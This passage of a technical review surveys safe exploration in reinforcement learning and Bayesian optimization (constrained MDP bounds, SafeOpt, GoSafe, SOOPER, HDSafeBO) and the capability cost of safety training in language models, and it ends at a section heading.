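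A return requirement can exclude states in which the system could stay safe forever. A flat basin with no way out might be the best place for a rover to work, and the rover could stay there without harm, but CoLSafe-MDP would never let it enter. Yang and colleagues use a weaker requirement. Their feasible zone contains every combination of state and action after which the system can stay within the limit forever, so it would include entering the basin. They can drop the return requirement because they assume that an operator can start the system in any state. Without such resets, a rover that entered the basin could no longer collect data anywhere else.

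### What strict limits cost in samples

A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on a running total, such as the expected total penalty over an episode. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) calculate how much more data a learner needs if its final policy may not exceed the limit at all. Their learner uses a simulator that can show a random outcome of any action in any state, so it can't harm anyone while learning. The result therefore measures the extra data needed for strictness separately from any needed for careful exploration.

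Let N be the number of state-action pairs and H the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If each step's reward counts for 99% of the one before, H is 100. Let ρ be the largest slack that any policy could have. The learner wants a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs this many samples:

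**violation of up to ε allowed: N·H³/ε²**

**no violation allowed: N·H⁵/(ρ²·ε²)**

The first sample count is the same as for a problem with no constraint, and the second is (H/ρ)² times as large. If the largest slack, ρ, is 10% of its highest possible value, H, the strict version takes about 100 times as many samples, and if it is 1%, about 10,000 times as many.

The learner needs the extra samples because it has to aim for a limit slightly stricter than the real one, to allow for errors in its estimates. It can gain margin by sometimes following the safest policy, the one with the most slack, but that policy may earn much less reward. Suppose H is 100 and ρ is 10. To gain a margin of 0.1, the learner has to follow the safest policy 1% of the time, which may lose it 1 unit of reward. So to lose no more than 1 unit, it has to estimate its policy's constraint value to within about 0.1. If violations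 of up to 1 were allowed, an estimate to within about 1 would be enough, and that takes a hundredth of the data.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case. A tiny error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look forbidden, and the learner needs more samples to rule out such errors. The loss is still temporary, because a finite number of samples is enough whenever the slack is above zero.

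Later work extends these results, but the bounds still depend on slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a learner that must collect data by acting, one episode at a time. The bounds again grow like H³/ε² and H⁵/(ρ²·ε²), so learning from real episodes takes no more data, in order of magnitude, than learning from a simulator. The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies the learner tried, so individual policies may still break the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers systems judged by their long-run average reward, and its upper bound for the strict case also contains the factor 1/ρ².

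### Staying within the limit in every episode

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires safety during learning as well. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, and the expected cost of its policy must stay under the limit in every episode. At the start, it is given a strictly safe policy and that policy's slack, s.

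The algorithm, OptPess-LP, first repeats the known policy. Its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls as data accumulate. Once the estimate is below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, the algorithm starts to consider other policies. In each episode, it keeps only policies whose pessimistic cost estimates meet the limit, and plays the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

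With high probability, this learner never violates the limit, and its regret grows like √K/s. Regret is measured against the best safe policy, so there is no lock-out loss. This is possible partly because the limit applies to expected cost, so the learner can try new actions by lottery, as in the earlier drug example. It also helps that each episode begins afresh, so a rover that drives off a cliff starts the next episode back at the top.

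The bound proves that the loss fades, but this may take a very long time. For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, the bound falls below the most the learner could lose only after about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for cases where a safe policy exists and its slack is known, but the policy itself is not. The algorithm adds a safety margin to the limit and gradually reduces that margin. Regret still grows like √K/s, and the total violation stays below a fixed amount no matter how many episodes the learner plays. However, safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones in this total.

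In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) study a constraint that must hold at every step, so a violation at one step can't be cancelled out at another. In their setting, each state has at least one safe action, but the learner doesn't know which actions are safe.

A learner that doesn't know in advance which actions are safe can't avoid some violations. Wei and colleagues give an algorithm whose total violation grows like √K, and prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their learner explores aggressively at the start, trying actions that may be unsafe so that it can avoid the unsafe ones later. Earlier methods achieved zero violations under constraints that apply at every step, but they required a known safe action in every state or a known network of safe transitions. That is more knowledge than a bandit problem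 requires, where one known safe option can be enough to start from.

### Agents that must try everything

Instead of starting from a safety guarantee, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, start from a guarantee of good performance and ask what it implies for safety. Their main theorem concerns agents and environments that meet these conditions:

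1. The agent acts forever and nobody resets the environment. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that their total weight is finite.
2. The agent's performance guarantee covers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision.
3. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal". In each of these environments, with probability 1, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero.
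4. The true environment meets the "No Heaven" assumption. No course of action there has a value that approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards forever.

By the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognizable situation where some fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability above zero. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing most of its freedom to act.

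The proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has driven off a cliff 1,000 times and decides never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives perfect rewards forever after the 1,001st fall. In that environment the agent would stay far below the optimum, which contradicts its guarantee. So it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000, and approaches zero as the attempts continue.

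A destroyed agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best any policy could do from the agent's current position. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy does better. Asymptotic optimality therefore does not capture the loss, which would appear as growing regret against the best policy followed from the start.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for agents whose gap only has to shrink to zero on average. The event then either happens or is no longer accessible in a positive share of rounds. For existing asymptotically optimal agents, the results hold even without the No Heaven assumption.

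The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction will happen, so an agent could run for a very long time first. It also matters little where nothing can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

The theorem's most important condition is that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Safe learners such as SafeOpt and CoLSafe-MDP rule out most of them by assuming smoothness, and Liu and colleagues' learner assumes a finite number of states and regular resets. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict their guarantees, but it means researchers can't simply drop these assumptions to get a more general learner.

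An agent can also avoid the danger by giving up the guarantee of optimality. Like the seller in Rothschild's pricing model, an agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward may stop exploring once another trial no longer seems worthwhile. It may never find a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable in a dangerous world. They themselves propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

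### Recent guarantees and what they compare with

Work published in 2026 gives safety guarantees for continuous states and actions, such as those of a real vehicle. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one such algorithm, SOOPER. It guarantees performance relative to the best safe policy, while other methods guarantee it only relative to the best reachable one or give no guarantee about reward.

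| Work | What must stay within the limit | Standard of comparison | Main knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | expected cost of each episode | best safe policy | a fallback policy that works from every state |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | expected cost of each episode | best reachable policy | a policy with slack in every plausible model |
| Murali and colleagues | every state visited | best reachable policy | a safe seed set and the effect of every action |
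| Yang and colleagues | every state visited | none for reward | a range of models that contains the true one |

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the new action and then following the cautious policy to the end. If the total is under the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the learner can take an action if the estimate for the rest is 3, but not if it is 5.

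SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, even where it expects little reward. These visits enlarge the set of policies certified as safe, just as trying expanders enlarges SafeOpt's safe set. The regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where N is now the number of episodes and Γ measures how much information the data can provide. The average regret per episode approaches zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

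The guarantee covers the best safe policy because the theorem assumes that, from every state, following the cautious policy incurs no more cost than following the best safe policy. The learner can then switch to the cautious policy anywhere along the best policy's path without exceeding the budget, so once it is certain enough about the costs, it can follow the best policy all the way. The assumption excludes the rover whose best route leads down a cliff that its fallback policy can't handle. This removes the lock-out loss, but an engineer would need to know a lot about the system to justify the assumption.

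The theorem also assumes that the best safe policy lies strictly inside the limit. But as with mixtures of bandit options, a limit that lowers the best achievable reward puts the best safe policy exactly on the limit. Taken literally, the assumption therefore rules out any limit that lowers this reward. Wendl and colleagues allow the best policy to be arbitrarily close to the limit, so for such limits the comparison is presumably with a policy slightly inside the limit.

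*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the pessimistic estimate with a set of random models of the system. The learner may use a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in every model. With enough models, at least one is very probably close to the real system, so a policy that is safe in all of them is very probably safe in reality.

For a norm bound of 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires at least about 270 models if one number describes the system's state, and at least about 200 million if four numbers do. The paper reports that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller sets.

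Its performance guarantee applies only to policies that the learner can reach by gradual changes from its initial safe policies, with some margin to the limit at every point. The safe policies may form separate regions, and the guarantee doesn't cover regions without an initial safe policy. The learner needs less margin when it models the system more precisely, so greater precision can let it cross a narrow safe passage between two regions and turn a lock-out loss into a learning loss. Greater precision can't help if every path between the regions passes through unsafe policies.

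Yang and colleagues describe the point where exploration has to stop. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, starts with a range of possible outcomes for every action. It finds the largest feasible zone in which even the worst of these outcomes are safe, collects data there, and uses the data and the Lipschitz constant to rule out some outcomes elsewhere. The zone can then grow, which provides more data. This repeats until neither the zone nor the range of possible outcomes changes.

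They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process reaches this equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The final zone may still be smaller than the one the learner could use with perfect knowledge, because the learner isn't allowed to try the actions it is still uncertain about. If the feasible zone has separate parts, exploration will probably cover only the part where it began, unless someone restarts the system in another.

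Ruling out every impossible outcome is also NP-hard, so the practical version uses a faster test that misses some of them. This doesn't make exploration unsafe, but it can leave the model more uncertain than it needs to be given the data, and the zone can stop growing sooner as a result. The theory guarantees only the size of the zone, not the quality of the best policy inside it, so it doesn't show how much reward the learner loses.

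## Experiments in simulation and on physical machines

Theorems prove that a safe learner must miss better options on some problems, but they don't show how much worse its result will be on a typical machine. Most published experiments don't show this either, because they only compare a safe method's final result with its starting point. A method can end up with a controller twice as good as the one it started with that may still be far worse than the best safe controller.

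### What a test has to include

To measure lock-out loss, researchers have to know the value of a safe option that the learner can't reach. In a simulator, where failures do no harm, they can try a grid of settings and record the best one that meets the limit. On a real machine, they can compare a method that never breaks the limit with one that may break it while searching but has to finish with a safe setting. If the second method finishes with a better setting, the limit on the final setting can't explain the difference, since both settings meet it.

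The difference may still be learning loss if the strict learner only needed more trials, so researchers must also check that its certified safe set has stopped growing. If the second method does no better, this proves little, because both methods may have missed the same option.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduces Circle2D, a benchmark with a known best safe option. An agent must get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle, and the best safe place is a corridor cut into the far side. On the easiest of four levels, the forbidden zone is solid, so an agent can reach the corridor only by going round, which some agents did. The two hardest levels add more cuts in the circle, where an agent can settle for a worse position. None of the five algorithms tested, with three runs each, settled safely in the corridor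 on those two levels.

On the hardest levels, though, all five algorithms can enter the forbidden zone during training, so no safety rule blocked them. Most likely they got stuck in the nearer cuts. A certified learner could miss the corridor for the same reason, so a fair test would also run the same learner without certification.

### Stepping in when a trial goes wrong

SafeOpt picks a setting, lets the machine run and looks only at the result. But a robot passes through many positions during a trial, and a computer can watch it and step in. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to try settings that nobody has certified. Their method works in three stages:

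1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position until it has nothing more to learn there.
2. It tries certified controllers from other starting positions, which produces a map of the positions from which some known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries uncertified controllers. If the robot reaches the edge of the map, a backup controller that is safe from that position takes over.

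If a trial in the third stage ends without an interruption, the new controller joins the certified safe set, and SafeOpt can explore from there. An interrupted controller isn't necessarily unsafe, since the interruption shows only that the trial reached the edge of the map. GoSafe sets it aside and may try it again once the map has grown.

With probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe never breaks the limit and eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one its three stages can reach together. They can reach the best safe setting if the robot's path under that setting never touches the edge of the largest map the method can build. GoSafe cannot reach a setting that swings the robot through unmapped positions, even if that setting is safe.

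Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright. The learner tuned how strongly the motor reacts to the angles of the pole and the arm. The SafeOpt stage took 20 trials and the mapping stage took 100. The backup then cut short most of the uncertified trials, but one eventually led to a second safe region. The best controller in that region scored slightly higher than the best one SafeOpt had found, and the pole never fell.

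The researchers also tested expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which discourages settings that seem likely to fail but doesn't forbid them. EIC found a similarly good controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. SafeOpt's lock-out loss was therefore small on this machine, and GoSafe needed more than 100 extra trials to remove it.

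The trial counts aren't fully comparable, because EIC used a kernel length scale ten times as long, which speeds up the search. GoSafe ran with β fixed at 3, one of the rules of thumb that Fiedler and colleagues found to invalidate the safety guarantee. The absence of falls is therefore encouraging but doesn't confirm the theorem.

### What the backup must be able to do

GoSafe's map uses a grid of positions and speeds, which becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the machine's state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) builds the map without a grid or extra trials. When a controller completes a safe run, it would also have been safe starting from any state along the way, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Every safe run therefore adds all the states it visited to the map.

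During an uncertified trial, GoSafeOpt lets the machine continue only while some backup controller satisfies this condition:

**backup's safety margin ≥ L × (distance to a state the backup has visited + furthest the machine can move between readings)**

Suppose a backup controller keeps a robot arm at least 6 cm from a wall. Each centimetre of displacement changes this clearance by at most 2 cm, and the arm can move at most 1 cm between readings. The trial can continue as long as the arm stays within 2 cm of the backup's recorded path, since 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. If engineers cautiously assume the arm might move 3 cm between readings, the trial has to stop as soon as the arm leaves that path. An overcautious assumption can cause lock-out loss here, just as a high Lipschitz constant does in SafeOpt.

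Before the first uncertified trial, the engineers therefore need a safe starting controller, valid bounds on how fast safety can change and how far the machine can move, and sensors that capture everything relevant about its state. The limit also has to apply at each moment, like a minimum distance from an obstacle. If it applied to a running total, the interrupted trial and the backup could each stay within the limit but exceed it together. A backup is also useless if nobody can stop the harm once it has begun, as when a patient has already swallowed a pill.

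Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that it finds a nearly best safe setting if the certified safe set ever contains a setting from which SafeOpt's growth rule can reach the best one. SafeOpt has to reach the best setting from its original seed.

### How much the backup recovers

In the most direct test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target position, and the learner tuned two numbers that trade accuracy against effort. Sukhija and colleagues first ran a grid search, which found two separate safe regions and the best setting overall. They then ran SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt 20 times each, with 200 trials per run. SafeOpt never found the second region. It also hardly improved on its starting controller, because its seed already included nearly the best setting in the region where it started. More trials in that region could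 have improved the result very little, so nearly all of SafeOpt's remaining loss was lock-out loss.

GoSafeOpt found the second region, and its best setting came within 0.007 of the grid search's best. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps, not during uncertified trials protected by the backup. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β would prevent these failures but also slow the search.

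In the second simulation, the arm had to follow a path as fast as possible without straying too far from it, and the learner tuned four parameters. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems, and neither method broke the limit in 20 runs. EIC, which was allowed to break the limit, performed only about as well as GoSafeOpt and made more than 15 unsafe trials on average.

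The team then tuned a real arm that had to follow a path near a wall, with three runs of 50 trials per method. Again there were no violations, and GoSafeOpt found a better controller than the SafeOpt variant. GoSafeOpt's controller was also stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more closely.

This result is harder to interpret because nobody could run a grid search on the real arm. Sukhija and colleagues say they can't prove the arm has separate safe regions. The SafeOpt variant might have found the same controller with more than 50 trials, in which case the difference was learning loss. GoSafeOpt also chose the highest stiffness the experiment allowed in two of the three directions, so a stiffer controller might have been better.

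### Reinforcement learning benchmarks

Most tests of safe reinforcement learning compare algorithms on standard simulated tasks. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) also includes less restricted versions of its own method in the comparison. The method learns several possible models of its environment and uses only policies that are safe in all of them. It first enlarges the set of safe policies by visiting states where its predictions are uncertain, then pursues reward.

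On two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the learner explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A method that checked safety only against the average prediction did incur them, as did one that ignored safety while exploring, but both ended with higher rewards.

This difference, which As and colleagues call the price of pessimism, may combine all three kinds of loss. The higher-scoring policies may have been unsafe, in which case part of the difference comes from the safety constraint itself. Ten episodes may also have been too few for the safe set to finish growing.

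The team also tested ActSafe on navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, with ten runs per task and camera images as input. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method, but behaved much more safely. Every method began with 200,000 steps without an enforced safety limit. These steps made up less than 5% of the data, but they gave the learners data on dangerous situations that a strictly safe learner would have had to avoid. The results may therefore understate how much reward a learner would lose if it had to be strictly safe from the first step.

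On three harder tasks, where the agent gets a reward only at the goal, ActSafe broke the safety limit once but did far better than a version that only pursued reward. That version probably got stuck for the same reason as Safe-UCB in the tests by Sui and colleagues.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER, which switches to a cautious policy whenever it risks exceeding the cost budget, on five simulated tasks with five runs each. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. This comparison excludes methods that exceeded the budget, so it can't show whether they found better policies. Wendl and colleagues judge safety by the average cost over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the budget.

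In another test, SOOPER started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps. It earned more reward than all three competing methods, two of which have no safety guarantee during learning. This result shows no sign of lock-out loss but doesn't rule it out, because those two methods may have been worse learners.

### What happens when the confidence parameter is loosened

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) directly measured what a learner gains by accepting more risk. A simulated robot has to cross an area with hidden hazards, such as craters, and each step may land it away from where it aimed. The robot predicts the danger at each point with a Gaussian process and enters only places where the estimated danger plus β standard deviations is acceptable.

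In the loosened version, the robot multiplies β by 0.99 whenever it can't find anywhere safe to go next, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a place that barely passes has about a 7% chance of being unsafe if the model is right. The baseline is an earlier safe exploration method that assumes every step lands exactly where the robot aimed. The robot made 425 runs with each method across eight maps.

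| Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Baseline, loosened | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, loosened | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, probably best indicates lock-out. Under the stricter rule, 97 of the robot's 425 runs ended with neither success nor a violation, compared with 7 under the looser rule. Loosening β led to 77 more successes and 13 more violations, so many of the stalled robots probably had a safe route that the stricter rule blocked. The change is worthwhile if a violation is less than about six times as bad as a failure to reach the goal.

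The robot with loosened constraints takes extra risks only after it has stopped out of caution, which probably helps explain why the trade-off is so favourable. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations and failures to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

Caution can also help a system succeed, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation. Safe Stochastic Explorer was safer and more successful than the baseline. In a separate test where a step went as intended only 35% of the time, it succeeded in all 80 runs, while the baseline succeeded in 35% and broke the safety limit in the rest.

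The assumed amount of noise has a similar effect to β. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push past identical-looking objects of different weights without tipping any too far. With an assumed noise variance of 0.000175, the arm succeeded in 45 of 55 runs and broke the tipping limit in 2. Raising it to 0.0002 eliminated the violations but reduced the successes to 42.

### Crossing an unsafe gap by optimism

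SafeOpt cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings, but HDSafeBO, the method Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) present in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, can. It assesses each setting separately instead of working outwards from a certified one, and it can permit a setting if the upper end of that setting's estimated safety range meets the limit. A setting beyond the gap often passes this test because the learner has little data on it, which makes the range wide.

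The user chooses α, the lowest acceptable probability that a trial is safe. If the model estimates a setting's safety margin at −0.4 with a standard deviation of 1, the setting has about a 34% chance of being safe. HDSafeBO permits it if α is 30% but not if α is 90%. The method is optimistic only when α is below 50%. Above that, it must use the low end of the range, as SafeOpt does, and loses much of its ability to cross gaps.

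In the nine-setting example, an optimistic learner could jump from setting 4 to setting 8 and double its reward, but it could just as easily try setting 5, which is unsafe. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the expected total violation, but they don't guarantee that a whole run will be safe. The bound grows roughly like the square root of the number of trials if the information those trials can provide grows slowly. HDSafeBO also limits the damage by searching only within a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box shrinks after repeated failures, so the learner can cross a gap only if the box reaches the other side.

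One experiment compared HDSafeBO with five other methods on random functions with 1,000 inputs, in 100 runs of 500 samples each. HDSafeBO's best safe result averaged 3.96, while the next best method averaged 3.07. About 19% of its samples were unsafe, slightly fewer than the 22% or 23% for the others. SafeOpt couldn't expand its safe set beyond the starting points. Optimism made the search possible, but the resulting failure rate would be intolerable on many real machines.

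### Patients, cars and phone networks

Wei and colleagues also used HDSafeBO with a paraplegic patient who had electrodes implanted in the spinal cord. They looked for stimulation patterns that activate one leg muscle without affecting the others. Starting from 132 patterns based on clinical experience, they ran 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of the recommended patterns were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

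About 0.6% of the trials were unsafe, a far lower rate than in the simulation. Clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range of patterns, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method could make more unsafe choices on an unfamiliar problem. Nobody can tell whether much better patterns exist outside that range without testing them on the patient.

The same uncertainty affects most tests on real equipment. Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. They started with a policy from a simulator and repeated the training five times. The final policy earned about twice as much reward as the original and met the safety limit throughout. But the team reported no results from a less restricted method on the real car, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a safe policy could have been. Berkenkamp and colleagues' work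 on tuning a flying robot also lacks this comparison.

Shinde and colleagues had a real robot arm push past cans of different weights in two arrangements. The arm reached the other side both times without tipping a can too far, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. This shows the benefit of caution but not its drawbacks, since the comparison was with a method that did not account for safety.

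In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) try to reduce lock-out loss in mobile networks by using data from other antennas. An operator might want to change an antenna's tilt to give users faster connections while keeping enough of them in range of a usable signal. Evaluating a new setting can take up to a day.

CoSBO finds the antenna whose performance responds to another parameter, such as beam width, most like the new antenna's does. It then adds ten data points from that antenna to the new antenna's model before the search begins. In one simulated example, the borrowed data opened three separate safe regions. In simulations, CoSBO also needed fewer trials early in the search than a standard version of SafeOpt.

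The safety of these jumps depends on how similar the antennas really are. Two antennas might respond alike to a wider beam but differently to a change of tilt if one stands on a hill. CoSBO measures similarity by correlation, which shows whether two curves rise and fall together but not whether they are equally high. A tilt that keeps enough users connected at one antenna could therefore leave too many without a signal at another.

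Because these antennas are simulated, researchers could try every tilt and find out exactly what each search missed. On a live network, the same check could take months and would cut off some customers.

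## Language models: what safety training costs in capability

Nobody can check every answer a language model might give, whereas researchers can try every tilt of a simulated antenna. Developers therefore let the model answer freely during training, teach it to prefer safe answers, and test the finished model on harmful requests. The studies that measure how this training affects capability don't require verified safety at any training step. In several of them, the model writes harmful answers during training and learns from the low scores. These studies therefore measure how much capability a finished model has lost, while the theorems on safe exploration address what a learner would miss if every step had to be shown safe in advance.

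### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2017 article listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Yudkowsky argued that aligning a general AI adds significant development time. The Forum's entry also describes two responses to the tax, helping developers bear it or reducing it.

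Christiano's tax covers only some of the losses from making a system safe. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah points out that Christiano separates alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do, from competence, and applies the tax only to alignment.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) describes three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the money, computation and staff time that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3 itself. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but the process later took three because the team could reuse data and code.

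Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, the extra computation is 30%, although Leike's post gives 40% because it also counts the first answer. The measure works only if extra attempts can restore the lost performance. If they can't, the tax is infinite, which makes it more like a lock-out loss than a delay.

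### The first measurements

The first studies mostly found small losses, and sometimes gains. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that larger models did not incur significant "alignment taxes", meaning losses in capability from alignment. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. InstructGPT got worse at some question-answering and translation tests, but mixing in some of the original training text removed most of the loss. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), which proposes a geometric model of the tax, describes these losses as "minimal regressions".

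Leike recounts that people also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By that standard, the alignment tax was strongly negative. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same year that this kind of training lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised larger models' scores on some of them.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of how alignment reduces a model's capabilities, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which averages the model's weights from before and after alignment, but a slight loss remained.

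### The safety tax on reasoning models

Much larger losses appeared in 2025 in models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while responses in the other, SafeChain, begin with lengthy reasoning.

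The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal training removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. This very large loss in performance came from only ten minutes of training on eight processors.

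Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their results on two other models suggest that much of the capability loss brought no gain in safety. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did less damage to the second model because the SafeChain texts came from a closely related model and so resembled what the second model already wrote.

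The short reasoning examples in DirectRefusal might have taught the model to reason less, but length alone probably doesn't explain the loss in capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and capability.

### Changing less of the model

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that safety training damages capability by changing too much of the model. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each table it is applied to fixed and adds a correction built from two much thinner tables. In a 5,000 by 5,000 table, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers,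 while the smallest LoRA correction, of rank 1, has only 10,000.

Earlier research suggests that refusing harmful requests depends on only a few directions inside a model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning on refusals nevertheless changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. They repeated the DirectRefusal training with rank-1 LoRA on reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models became about as safe as after full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to their original levels. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

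Their theory also predicts when LoRA will fail. In a simplified linear model, the damage to an existing skill is roughly proportional to the unneeded rank divided by the number of dimensions the skill occupies. The same unneeded rank does about ten times as much damage to a skill with 10 dimensions as to one with 100. They expect reasoning to occupy many dimensions and instruction-following fewer, and LoRA stopped working well when they applied it to an instruction-following model.

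*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example of this failure. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation alone and then with a second stage, DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell shows the instruction-following score, then the score for handling harmful requests safely; higher is better for both.

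| Method | After imitation | After imitation and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.33 / 44.83 | 64.33 / 44.83 |
| Ordinary training | 57.30 / 90.48 | 51.94 / 95.53 |
| Averaged with the original | 61.74 / 66.65 | 60.44 / 73.44 |
| General data mixed in | 53.42 / 70.38 | 56.93 / 73.16 |
| LoRA | 51.39 / 95.54 | 29.39 / 100.00 |
| Projection | 63.03 / 87.37 | 63.96 / 97.14 |

LoRA produced the safest model but lost more than half of its instruction-following score after both stages. Averaging with the original model recovered capability but lost much of the safety. Projection kept most of the capability and most of the safety.

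### Steering around existing skills

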